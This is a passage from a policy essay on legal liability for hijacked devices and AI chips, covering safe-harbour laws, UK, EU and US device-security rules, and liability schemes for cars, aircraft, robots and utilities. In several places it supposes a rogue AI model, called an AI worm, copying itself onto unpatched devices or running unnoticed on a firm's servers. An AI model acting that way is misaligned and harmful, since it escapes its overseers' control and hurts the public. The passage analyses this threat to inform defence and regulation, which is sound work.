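Some American states try to encourage care by reducing the liability of firms that can show they took it. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives a business a defence to tort claims over a data breach if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The programme can be scaled to the firm's size and resources. A firm that qualifies avoids liability on those claims entirely, so the law resembles a negligence rule with a clearer standard. Shavell's reasoning suggests that it should give even firms with few assets a strong incentive to take care.

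A Texas law in force since September 2025 covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees. It protects them only from exemplary damages, which courts award as punishment, so victims can still recover their actual losses. The smallest firms qualify with simple measures such as password rules and staff training, while those with 100 employees or more need a full cybersecurity framework. Graduated requirements like these would suit hijacked equipment well, since a dental practice would have to do less than a regional hosting company. Utah's law denies the defence to a business that knew of a threat and did not act on it in reasonable time, which would fit the rule that an owner's duty begins with a warning.

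None of these laws would protect the architects in the earlier example, because they cover stolen personal information, not attacks launched from a firm's server. A safe harbour is useful only to owners who would otherwise be liable, so a legislature that made owners liable for such attacks could offer the defence in the same statute. But it would need to revise the frameworks, which mostly cover how a firm protects its data. For the owner of a rack of AI chips, it matters more whether a stranger's model could run there for a month unnoticed.

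A safe harbour also leaves the victim to bear the loss. A hospital that lost power because of a certified company's server would get nothing from that company. This is easier to accept if a fund compensates victims, or if the safe harbour blocks only punitive damages, as in Texas.

### Hiding, deleting and unplugging

The incentive to hide a break-in can be stronger than the incentive to prevent one. For the hosting company in the table, deleting records would be worth $250 a year if it halved the chance of detection, which is more than maintenance costs. The law can counter this by letting owners pay less if they are honest about a break-in. AT&T's customers paid half if they noticed the fraud first. China's amended law allows lighter penalties, or none, for operators that act early to undo the harm, and it requires them to keep logs for six months, so deleting logs sooner is an offence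 in itself. An American law could copy the discount more easily than the rule on logs, which would reduce privacy.

Giving up a device is often the right response. In Shavell's model, liability is beneficial when it discourages a risky activity that is worth less to the owner than the expected harm. Jiffy Lube probably lost little by closing a phone line that anyone could open with the company's name. But when a clinic removes a remote monitor because its lawyer is worried about liability, the patients are worse off and no one compensates them.

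Liability could also give intruders a new way to extort owners. A criminal who controlled a company's server could demand money not to attack a hospital from it, since the company would owe the damages. Ransomware groups already use the law against their victims. In November 2023 the group ALPHV reported one of its own victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the American securities regulator for failing to disclose the attack. An owner who reported the threat at once and disconnected the server should therefore have a defence, even if the server had been poorly secured.

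Most of the owners who pay would have broken no criminal law, while the attackers would usually escape. Witnesses at the FCC's hearing on telephone fraud said that prosecutors rarely took such cases, which needed a lot of work and often ended in suspended or short sentences. Bichler and Clarke report in *Eliminating Pay Phone Toll Fraud at the Port Authority Bus Terminal* that the hustlers' trade in illegal international calls from payphones at New York's main bus terminal proved highly resistant to police action. Grady's point about people whom damages cannot deter still supports suing owners, but the imbalance is a good reason to limit what an owner owes in proportion to his carelessness, as Sprint did with its $25,000. For small owners, such a limit would weaken deterrence only a little, because they could never have paid more.

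## Security laws for device makers in the UK, the EU and the US

Capping what careless owners owe would leave victims to bear most of their losses, so prevention matters more. Governments have mostly tried to prevent hijacking by regulating the companies that make and sell connected devices. The UK has done this since 2024, and stricter EU rules will apply from December 2027. The United States has a California law, some consumer-protection cases, a voluntary label and, since March 2026, a restriction on routers made abroad. If these measures made devices hard to hijack, there would be little need for owner liability.

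### Britain's three duties

The *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* came into force on 29 April 2024. It binds the makers, importers and distributors (including shops) of consumer products that can connect to the internet or another network. Its detailed rules, the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023), give makers three duties.

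Each device must have its own password or let the user choose one. A maker cannot number its passwords in sequence, or derive them from serial numbers without proper encryption. Mirai's list of logins would be nearly useless against a camera that met this rule.

Makers must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and say when the person reporting one can expect a reply. Finally, they must publish a support period with an end date. They can extend the period but cannot shorten it, and they must show it on their own websites as prominently as the product's main features.

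The regulations set no minimum support period, so a maker that promised updates for one month would comply. They also do not require updates to install automatically, so they would have done little against KadNap, which apparently spread through routers whose owners had not installed the available fixes.

The government's guidance, *Regulations*, lists the excluded products, which include laptops, desktop computers, medical devices, smart meters and electric vehicle charge points. Most vehicles have also been exempt since February 2025. A rack of AI chips in a data centre is not a consumer product, so the law doesn't cover the equipment for which owner liability makes the most sense.

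In the UK, makers certify their own compliance in a statement that accompanies the product. They don't need independent laboratory testing, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. Certain Japanese and Singaporean security labels are also accepted as proof of compliance.

The maximum penalty in the UK is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, plus up to £20,000 for each day the breach continues after the payment deadline. The money goes to the government, so victims of a hijacked camera get none of it.

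### Enforcement by OPSS

The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), a government regulator, enforces the law. According to its *Consumer connectable product security regulations* (2024), OPSS can order a company to comply, stop sales, require a recall or impose a fine, and it can ask a court to order forfeiture of the products. A company that ignores a notice commits an offence.

OPSS publishes all its formal enforcement actions every six months, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Business and Trade*. Its lists for April to September 2025 and October 2025 to March 2026 contain no notice, recall or fine under the device-security law. Any action since March 2026 would appear in a later list.

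In the same twelve months, OPSS completed more than 100 product assessments and checked more than 200 makers' policies for receiving reports of flaws. It bought smart locks, thermostats, plugs and children's devices to test, advised businesses and ran a consumer campaign. It helped companies correct some breaches, but its annual report does not include how many it found. OPSS described this work as building evidence for future enforcement, which suggests that it had taken no formal action in the law's first year either.

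The regulator, OPSS, has been stricter with makers of one type of toughened glass. It made unannounced visits to 28 of them in Britain, and none could at first produce a compliant declaration of performance. OPSS served nine prohibition notices and warned 25 of the companies about their future conduct. By March 2026, the makers had carried out 88 percent of the required actions. OPSS may have treated device makers more gently because the device security law is new, and the government's guidance says that enforcement will take account of the law's maturity.

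But a large maximum fine deters little if companies don't expect to pay it. Suppose securing a million cameras costs their maker £2 million, and the fine for failing to secure them would be £10 million. A maker that cares only about money will secure the cameras if it thinks the chance of a fine is above one in five. The enforcement record so far gives it no reason to think the chance is that high. Buterin's rule would also deter little if equipment owners didn't expect to have to pay.

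Makers may still have changed their products, because competitors and consumer groups can easily check a published support period. Nobody seems to have measured whether they did. A survey of makers that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned before the law took effect, *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), could serve as a baseline for a later comparison. An interim government review was under way in August 2026, when officials planned to ask businesses about costs and benefits at a meeting announced in TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026). The government must publish a full review by April 2029.

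### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers almost all hardware and software that connects to a network and requires much more of makers. They may not sell a product with a known flaw that attackers could exploit. The default settings must be secure. Where suitable, security updates must install automatically unless the user turns this off.

Makers must fix security flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, unless people can be expected to use the product for less time. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Where technically possible, the device must also tell its owner when that date arrives.

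Importers and distributors must check that the maker has met its obligations. Makers can assess most products themselves, but routers, security cameras and smart locks need an outside assessment unless the maker follows official European standards. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties take effect in stages. According to ComplexDiscovery, the rules on the bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026, the duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026, and the rest will apply from 11 December 2027. The rest includes the article on fines, so for the first fifteen months makers seem to have a reporting duty without the fines meant to enforce it.

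A maker must report any flaw in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. ITCKO's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification. A final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix is available. Reports go through one website to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) says that organisations that support open-source software must also report if they are involved in developing the product.

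The site opened on time, according to *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. Until then, companies had mostly shared such information voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026).

The reporting duty also covers products already on the market, so it is the only part of the Act that applies to a camera sold in 2021. Makers must tell affected users about the flaw and what to do about it. If a law made owners liable only after a warning, this notice could count as the warning, provided it reached the owner and was hard to mistake for a scam.

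The system may be too slow for an AI worm like the Toronto prototype, because a maker's reporting deadline starts only when it learns of the attacks. For security reasons, a national team can also delay sending a report to its counterparts in other countries, under terms that the European Commission set in December 2025. The delay can stop more attackers from learning of a flaw while the maker prepares a fix, but it also keeps the flaw from people who could be looking for the worm.

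### The radio equipment rules

Some EU security duties already apply. Since 1 August 2025, wireless devices that can connect to the internet have had to meet security requirements under the Radio Equipment Directive. The requirement most relevant to botnets is that a device must not harm the network or misuse its resources in a way that seriously degrades service. Others protect personal data and guard against fraud.

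The official technical standards for the EU rules allow devices that let users skip setting a password. The European Commission accepted the standards but refused to presume that such devices comply, so their makers need an outside assessment. This decision could prevent more hijackings than a campaign asking buyers to choose good passwords.

Each member state sets its own penalties, and national authorities can order unsafe products off the market. No fine for poor device security under these rules seems to have attracted public attention so far. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties, which cover the same issues, will apply from December 2027.

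### Suing the maker of a hacked product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to Buterin's proposal, because it lets victims claim damages. Makers are strictly liable for harm caused by defective products, including software, and courts must consider a product's cybersecurity when deciding whether it is defective. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date.

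Under the directive, a maker's liability stays the same even if a third party's act, such as exploiting a security flaw, helped to cause the damage. This removes the defence of an intervening act that the architects could try in an American negligence case. A maker is also liable if its product became unsafe because the maker failed to supply a security update that was within its control.

Suing makers eases the problem that each owner's device contributes too little to count as a cause. In the earlier example of 100,000 cameras attacking a payment service, 50,000 would have been enough to cause the outage. If one company had made 60,000 of the cameras, the other 40,000 would have been too few, so the company's products would have been a necessary cause even though no single owner's camera was. This would not hold if the attacker had spare cameras of another make.

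The payment service still couldn't use the directive, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. If the cameras had taken a hospital offline and a patient had died, the patient's family could claim. The directive doesn't cover lost sales, and American negligence law mostly doesn't either, though that matters less in a catastrophe with many deaths.

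A more important gap arises when an owner does not install an update. According to the directive's preamble, a maker that supplied the update should not be liable for its absence. The maker might therefore have a good defence against a family harmed through a router like those in KadNap, and nothing in the directive makes the router's owner pay. Owner liability could fill that gap, although the family could also argue that a router which leaves updating to its owner is defective by design.

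Britain still uses its older product liability law, which lawyers have struggled to apply to software. The government has asked the Law Commission to review it, with a consultation planned for the second half of 2026, according to the law firm CMS.

### California's law and the federal cases

California's device-security law took effect on 1 January 2020. It requires makers to give connected devices "reasonable" security features suited to the device and the information it handles. If people can log in to the device from outside the local network, the maker meets the standard by giving each unit its own password or making the user set a new one before first use. The law doesn't mention support periods or require updates.

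Only the state's attorney general and local government lawyers can enforce California's law, so victims cannot sue under it. It also does not require shops or online marketplaces to check what they sell. No enforcement case seems to have become public in nearly seven years. Makers might still follow the law across the country, since making a separate camera for California would cost more than printing a password on each label.

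The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has brought cases against individual router makers. In 2016 it settled with ASUS, a Taiwanese manufacturer. The FTC alleged that ASUS had sold routers with "admin" as both the username and the password, and that its update checker often told owners their software was current when it was not. Hackers had gained access to storage devices that more than 12,900 customers had attached to their routers. ASUS paid no fine, but it agreed to notify customers of updates and to have its security audited every two years for twenty years.

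That order was still in force when KadNap hijacked Asus routers that were apparently missing the company's updates. The botnet suggests that telling owners about an update is much less effective than installing it for them. It doesn't prove that the settlement failed, because there might have been more victims without the order.

The FTC's case against D-Link, another Taiwanese maker, was harder. In 2017 it accused the company of leaving flaws in its routers and cameras, including a built-in camera login that owners could not change, with "guest" as both username and password. The judge dismissed the unfair-practice claim because the FTC had not identified any consumer harmed by the flaws. The parties settled the remaining claims in 2019, and D-Link agreed to a security programme with outside assessments for ten years.

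The ruling shows why consumer protection law is poorly suited to fighting botnets. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. When someone hijacks a camera, the serious harm falls on people who never bought it. The FTC can still act when a company lies about its security, as it said ASUS had, but a company can avoid that by making no promises about security.

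### The federal label and the router restriction

In March 2024, the FCC approved a voluntary label, the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, for devices that passed security tests. The label would come with a code linking to information such as the support period and whether updates install automatically. It was meant to help buyers tell secure devices from insecure ones. But UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to run the programme, withdrew in December 2025 after the FCC began investigating its links with China, and no product carried the label at that time.

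A label might not change many purchases anyway. A YouGov study for OPSS found that British shoppers on online marketplaces cared most about price, convenience and reviews, and that many assumed anything on sale there was safe. In a separate survey, 71 percent agreed that products sold in the UK are generally safe because of regulation. People who believe this have little reason to look for a label, and they would be surprised to learn that they were liable for harm done through a legally sold camera.

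In March 2026 the FCC took a much blunter approach to routers. It stopped authorising new models made abroad, as nearly all routers are, unless the maker obtains a conditional approval. Americans can keep the routers they have. Amazon's Eero and Netgear obtained exemptions, but the terms are not public, according to Bode (2026), in *Cable Lobbyists Show How Trump FCC’s Extortive ‘Foreign Router Ban’ Isn’t Workable*. Bode is a fierce critic of the FCC, and his speculation about bribes is unsupported, but his complaint about secrecy is reasonable.

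In June the cable industry association NCTA asked the FCC to waive the restriction for its members. It said shortages of memory chips and other components made it impossible to move production quickly, and that customers could lose access to broadband. AT&T had already asked for similar relief.

The restriction depends on where a company makes a router, which is a poor guide to how easily someone can hijack it. A foreign maker could keep supplying automatic updates for years after an American one had stopped. Country of origin matters more for a separate risk, that a foreign government might force a maker to help its spies. If the restriction makes new routers scarcer or more expensive, households will also keep their old ones longer, and old routers are the most likely to lack updates.

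### What the laws prevent

The table compares the laws against the ways in which people have actually hijacked devices.

| Weakness | UK law | EU Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same factory password on every unit, as with Mirai | Banned | Banned in effect | Banned in effect for remote logins |
| Available update not installed, as apparently with KadNap | Not covered | Automatic updates by default where suitable | Not clearly covered |
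| Maker has stopped sending updates | Maker must state the end date | Usually at least five years' support, with a stated end date | Not covered |
| Malware installed before sale, as with BADBOX 2.0 | Not clearly covered | Banned | Probably not "reasonable" |
| Device sold before the law applied | Not covered | Reporting only | Not covered |

Lawmakers have dealt best with factory passwords, but attackers have already moved on to other weaknesses. The EU's rules should do much more against unpatched flaws, though they won't apply in full until December 2027.

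Old devices still in use limit the effect of all these laws. Suppose households use a camera for eight years on average and replace one eighth of them each year. Half of the cameras sold before December 2027 would still be in use in December 2031, and the last would be replaced in 2035. If human-level AI arrives as soon as Buterin feared, the EU's law will leave many vulnerable devices in use when their security matters most.

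Even after the old cameras have gone, some of the new ones will be past their support period. If makers stop updates at the five-year minimum and owners keep cameras for eight years, three in every eight cameras will get no updates. Suppose an AI worm can exploit a flaw in each of those. The earlier illustrative figure was five break-ins per copy if every machine were vulnerable. With three-eighths of them vulnerable, each copy would still break into almost two machines, so the worm would spread.

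| Years of support | Years of use | Share past support | New copies per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 37.5 percent | 1.9 |
| 5 | 7 | 28.6 percent | 1.4 |
| 5 | 6 | 16.7 percent | 0.8 |
| 7 | 8 | 12.5 percent | 0.6 |

The worm dies out if owners replace their cameras after six years or if makers support them for seven. Lawmakers could require seven years of support by changing one number in the Cyber Resilience Act. Replacement after six years would require nearly every household to throw away a working camera two years early, and owner liability would have to be a very strong incentive to achieve that. But longer support helps only while the maker is still in business, so somebody would still have to deal with the cameras of companies that have closed.

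### Sellers abroad

Security laws for device makers have little effect if nobody can enforce them. Many cheap cameras and TV boxes in British and European homes come from sellers in China, who may have no office in the buyer's country and can open a new online shop under another name.

The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) has some experience of acting against overseas sellers of dangerous toys. In November 2025 it ordered two Chinese sellers to withdraw toys that posed a choking risk, and the marketplaces AliExpress and OnBuy removed the listings. This stopped sales through those pages but did not retrieve the toys already sold. Earlier that year OPSS had ordered other Chinese sellers to recall dangerous toys from their customers, though those orders would be hard to enforce.

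Pressure on marketplaces seems to work better. OPSS talks regularly to companies such as Amazon, eBay and TikTok Shop, and they have removed tens of thousands of potentially non-compliant baby products. OPSS has also inspected warehouses that store and post goods for online sellers, and customs officers have helped it stop some shipments. A 2025 Act lets the government impose new duties on marketplaces, and ministers began consulting on those duties in March 2026.

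These methods could work for devices, but insecure cameras are harder to recognise than unsafe toys. An inspector can see that a small part comes off a toy, whereas finding a hidden flaw in a camera may take a specialist several days. OPSS would probably do best with a short list of models already found in botnets, like the one the FBI published after the SocksEscort takedown.

EU law gives victims a defendant nearer than a foreign maker. Companies can sell radio equipment in the EU only if a business based there takes responsibility for it. Under the new liability directive, a victim can sue the importer of a foreign maker's product. If there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU, the victim can sue the fulfilment house, and in some circumstances the online marketplace. When the maker is missing, these firms are much better defendants than the family that bought the TV box.

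### What would be left for owners

For a new device with a bad factory password, owner liability would mostly duplicate the maker's duty. Owner liability could also weaken that duty, as British banks' experience with card fraud suggests. Courts should at least not reduce what a maker owes because the owner kept a password that the maker chose.

The case for owner liability is stronger when the owner has not installed an available update, particularly while the new liability directive gives makers a defence in such cases. If the Cyber Resilience Act works, these cases will become less common, because most devices sold after 2027 will update themselves. The devices that still miss updates will often belong to people who turned automatic updates off. It is fairer to hold someone responsible for that decision than for failing to understand a router, although some people will have turned updates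 off because an earlier update broke their device.

A law could also reasonably require owners to act when support ends, if the maker has published the date. But a duty that begins on that date would let the maker decide when the owner becomes responsible. In Britain, a maker could promise one month of updates, and its customers would be liable from the second month. A legislature that wanted owner liability for unsupported devices should therefore first set a minimum support period, as the EU has, and require devices to notify their owners when that period ends.

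Owner liability would add more for servers than for other equipment. The Cyber Resilience Act will cover many servers as products, so their makers will have to supply secure hardware and software. But makers can't stop a hosting company from postponing updates, reusing a password or ignoring an alarm. Some large operators have security duties under laws on critical infrastructure, but a medium-sized company renting out AI chips may fall outside them. That company is then the only party with both the access and the staff to notice a stranger's model running on its servers.

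## Vehicles, drones, robots and industrial controllers

The owner of a hijacked lorry is easier to sue than the owner of a hijacked server, because a lorry can kill people directly while a server usually does its harm through other machines. If an intruder steers a lorry into a crowd, that lorry plainly caused the injuries, whereas a botnet attack rarely depends on any single camera. The injuries are physical, so the rule against claims for pure economic loss does not apply. The victims also know which lorry hit them, and its registration leads to an owner who must normally have insurance.

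The owner may still have had no way to keep the intruder out. The harm from one hijacked lorry would also fall well short of a catastrophe, so Buterin's rule might not cover it. An AI would need thousands of vehicles, or one very dangerous site, to do harm on the scale he had in mind. But lawmakers have already decided who pays when some of these machines hurt people, and in several cases they explicitly considered hijacking.

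### Self-driving cars

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it on a highway. Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the flaw. Sprint, whose network connected the cars, also blocked the route the researchers had used, which protected owners who had not yet installed the fix. As with Mirai, the maker and the network operator could act on behalf of all owners, and an owner could do little except accept the repair.

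Britain decided who would pay for accidents caused by self-driving cars before any were on sale. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer must pay when an insured car injures somebody while driving itself, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then claim the money from whoever was responsible. If the car belongs to a public body that is exempt from buying insurance, the owner pays. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The road ahead*, calls the scheme onerous for insurers because they must pay the whole claim before starting potentially long legal battles with makers and software developers.

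The Act also addresses owners who don't install updates. If a crash results directly from a missing update that the insured person knew, or should have known, was safety-critical, the policy can exclude that person's own injuries. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian, but it can recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy allows. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the minister Baroness Sugg wrote that the clause was for the small number of situations in which the insured person needs to act.

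This arrangement handles the judgment-proof problem better than Buterin's rule. Suppose a hijacked car does £2 million of harm to a pedestrian, and its owner, who has £20,000, had ignored warnings about a critical update for months. The insurer pays the pedestrian the full £2 million, since only property damage has a cap, currently £1.2 million per accident. It can recover at most £20,000 from the owner, so it has a strong reason to check that the car is up to date before renewing the policy.

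The Act does not mention hijacking, and whether it covers a hijacked car could depend on whether a person or an AI is steering. Under the Act, a car is driving itself only if it is "not being controlled, and does not need to be monitored, by an individual". If a criminal steered the car remotely, an individual would be controlling it, and the insurer could argue that the Act did not apply. If an AI steered it, no individual would be in control, so the Act would probably apply. The criminal's victims could probably still get compensation, but they would have to claim under the rules for stolen cars or from the Motor Insurers' Bureau.

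UN Regulation No. 155 is meant to prevent such attacks. To get a new type of car approved, the maker must show that it manages cybersecurity during design, during production and while the car is in use. The EU has applied this rule to all new cars since July 2024, and Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan there because the old design did not comply. Security laws for cameras seem to have had no effect this visible. A carmaker needs approval before it can sell a car, while a camera maker mostly risks a penalty afterwards.

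### Aircraft and drones

The treaty rule most similar to Buterin's proposal is in the *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* (1952), signed in Rome. The operator of an aircraft must pay for damage on the ground if the victim proves that the aircraft caused it. The registered owner is presumed to be the operator unless he proves that somebody else was. If someone uses the aircraft without the consent of the person entitled to control its navigation, that person is jointly and severally liable with the user unless he proves that he took due care to prevent the unauthorised use.

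The Rome rule puts the burden of proof on the airline, which has the evidence. A family whose house was destroyed by a stolen plane cannot know how the airline guarded its hangar. The treaty also caps the airline's liability according to the aircraft's weight. The original limit for each death was 500,000 gold francs, worth about 29 kilograms of gold. The hijacker's liability is unlimited. Neither the operator nor the owner is liable for damage that results directly from armed conflict or civil disturbance.

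An AI hijacker would not fit this scheme, because Article 4 applies when "a person" makes use of the aircraft, and an AI is not a person in law. On a literal reading, an airline that owned the plane could not use the due-care defence or name another person as the operator. An airline that had taken due care would therefore owe damages if an AI took over its plane, but nothing if a human did. A court might avoid this result by reading the article more generously, but anyone drafting a new rule could avoid it more easily by writing "person or system".

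The convention covers only damage caused in one member country by an aircraft registered in another. It had 51 parties in 2022, and the United States never joined. In 2009 governments drafted a separate treaty on terrorist attacks using aircraft, with an international fund to compensate victims for damage above the operator's liability cap, but too few countries have ratified it for it to take effect.

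National rules matter more for drones. Germany's Aviation Act makes a drone's keeper strictly liable for injuries. As with a stolen car, the keeper stays liable for unauthorised use only if their own fault made it possible. Even hobbyists must have liability insurance. The law caps damages at roughly $1 million for the lightest class of aircraft. Britain requires insurance for commercial flights with a drone of any weight, but not for hobby flights with drones under 20 kilograms. American rules require most drone owners to register their drones but not to insure them.

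EU law also requires aircraft insurance to cover risks including hijacking, sabotage, terrorism and unlawful seizure. Cyber insurers, by contrast, exclude the largest state-backed attacks. Insurers can accept such risks for aircraft partly because there are few aircraft, each has a known value and operator, and the law sets the amount of cover required. The EU rule exempts model aircraft under 20 kilograms, so it does not help much with the small drones that an AI could most easily find in large numbers.

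### Robots and their makers' servers

In 2025, security researchers reported a flaw in several walking robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company. An intruder within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot and use it to infect others nearby. Early in 2026, a man who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller found that the company's servers also gave him access to thousands of other people's machines. DJI fixed the fault centrally, without owners having to do anything.

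An owner could have reduced the risk in the Unitree case, for example by keeping the robot away from strangers. A buyer of the vacuum cleaner could only have kept it offline, because the weakness was on a DJI server. Owner liability would therefore be unfair for robots that depend on their maker's servers. It makes more sense for industrial robot arms, because a factory or its contractor usually programs them, and the factory can put them on a separate network and fence them off from people.

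No special rule on hijacked robots seems to exist, but nearly every American state requires employers to have insurance that compensates employees hurt at work, whoever was at fault. A warehouse worker crushed by a hijacked robot would normally receive medical costs and part of his wages without having to show how the intruder got in. A visitor injured by the same robot would have to bring a negligence claim against the warehouse or a product liability claim against the robot's maker.

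### A pumping station in Pennsylvania

Factories, power stations and waterworks use small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers to open valves and run pumps. On 25 November 2023, hackers took over one of these controllers at a pumping station owned by the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, a small town near Pittsburgh. The controller regulated water pressure for two neighbouring townships. An alarm went off, staff switched to manual operation, and the water stayed safe. The hackers left a message on the controller's screen declaring equipment made in Israel a legitimate target.

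Unitronics, the Israeli manufacturer, had shipped its controllers with the default password "1111". American agencies linked the attackers to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and counted at least 75 hijacked devices, at least 34 of them at American water facilities. According to the agencies, the attackers probably got in because the controllers were reachable from the internet and had a default password or none. The water authority could have prevented this in an afternoon. Unitronics could have prevented it for every customer by requiring a new password, and it changed its software to do so after the attacks.

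The attack needed neither AI nor a clever technique. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, which summarises a report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says most successful attacks still exploit known flaws, weak credentials and deception. The centre also expects a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

If the hackers had poisoned Aliquippa's water, a large award would have fallen on the people who pay the water bills, many of whom would also have been victims. The award would probably not have been large, because Pennsylvania gives local public bodies wide immunity and caps what they can owe for one event at $500,000. Even without the cap, liability would give a small public owner like Aliquippa a weaker incentive than it would give a private company, because Aliquippa cannot be put out of business for poor security and its managers do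 not pay the damages themselves.

Inspections might have worked better. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity during their regular surveys of water systems. Three states and two water industry associations sued, and a court suspended the requirement. The agency withdrew it in October, about six weeks before the Aliquippa attack.

### Operators' duties in Europe and Britain

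The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires operators of essential and other important services, including water, energy, health and cloud computing, to manage their cybersecurity risks. Their managers must approve and supervise the security measures. Operators must report a significant incident within 24 hours, give fuller details within 72 hours, and send a final report within a month. The maximum fine for essential operators is at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and for other important operators it is at least €7 million or 1.4 percent, whichever is higher.

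Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, and several missed the deadline by two years or more. The Dutch law took effect on 15 August 2026 and covers about 8,100 organisations, according to Legal 500's *Dutch NIS2 Implementation Completed* (2026). France's National Assembly passed its bill on first reading on 17 November 2026, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026), and the government expects it to cover more than 18,000 companies. Ireland had still not acted in August and risked the fines described in The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026). Ministers have since approved a bill, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published*.

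NIS2 generally leaves out firms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover, which would exempt many small waterworks. But the Dutch government can include a smaller organisation if disrupting its service could seriously affect public safety or health. A water authority like Aliquippa's would be an obvious candidate.

Britain's 2018 regulations already require operators of essential services to take appropriate and proportionate security measures. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover more companies, require a first report within 24 hours, and raise the maximum fine to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. It was still a bill on 11 November 2026, when HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) appeared. Compliance Hub (2026), an unofficial site, does not expect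 the main duties to apply until about 2028.

According to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*, the bill would cover data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner's business. It would also cover companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of electricity demand from household appliances, equal to about 43,000 home car chargers running at 7 kilowatts. A hijacker who switched all those chargers on or off at once could disturb the grid, and securing the company that controls them is far easier than persuading 43,000 households to secure their chargers.

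A 1-megawatt data centre could run roughly 700 H100 chips, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and the rest of the server. The Toronto worm needed one suitable chip. So the bill would leave out many smaller sites where an AI could run, although cloud companies that rent out computing power already have duties under the 2018 regulations.

In October 2026 the UK government said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks and ways to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer. A week later it proposed an amendment intended to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Reports of near misses would give owners some of the early experience that Buterin's rule lacks. Companies will be more willing to report near misses if nobody can use the reports to sue them.

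Some evidence suggests that duties like these influence spending. InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026), a Greek summary of a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, says organisations in critical sectors named compliance with regulation as their main reason for investing in security. This finding is self-reported and does not show that they spent the money well. The same report found that they generally felt unprepared to manage risks from their suppliers. Fines under these laws go to the state, so people poisoned by a hijacked waterworks would still need to sue for compensation.

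### Nuclear plants

Under the main international treaties, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for an accident, and victims cannot sue its suppliers instead, a rule lawyers call channelling. The operator is not liable if the accident results directly from war, civil war or insurrection, but it remains liable for ordinary sabotage and terrorism. It would therefore almost certainly have to pay if an AI hijacked its control systems and caused a release of radiation.

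In return, most countries cap the operator's liability and require insurance or another guarantee up to the cap. The European treaty in force since 2022 sets a minimum of €700 million, and Britain is raising its own limit in steps to €1.2 billion. Governments add public money above that. Germany has no cap, but its operators only have to guarantee a fixed amount.

The United States pools liability for nuclear accidents. Each plant has $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total more than $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at its competitors' plants. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the industry founded an institute that inspects members' plants and compares their performance.

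### The rules compared

| Equipment and rule | Who pays the victim | Fault standard | Defence | Insurance | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car, Britain | Insurer, which can then claim from others | None | Victim's own fault | Compulsory | On property damage only |
| Foreign aircraft, Rome Convention | Operator, jointly with any hijacker | Strict, but a hijacked operator can prove due care | Due care, armed conflict | Countries may require it | Depends on weight |
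| Drone, Germany | Keeper | Strict, but fault needed for unauthorised use | Unauthorised use without the keeper's fault | Compulsory | About $1 million for the lightest class |
| Robot injuring a worker, United States | Employer's insurer | None | Few | Compulsory in nearly every state | Benefits set by state law |
| Industrial controller, EU and Britain | Operator, if ordinary law allows a claim | Usually negligence, with fines for poor security | Reasonable care | No general duty | None in general, though some public owners have one |
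| Nuclear plant, international treaties | Operator alone | Strict, including for sabotage | War or insurrection | Compulsory | Usually at least €700 million, then public money |

Where the law makes an operator pay regardless of fault, it usually also requires insurance or limits the amount. Buterin's proposal mentions neither.

### Carrying the rules back to data centres and laboratories

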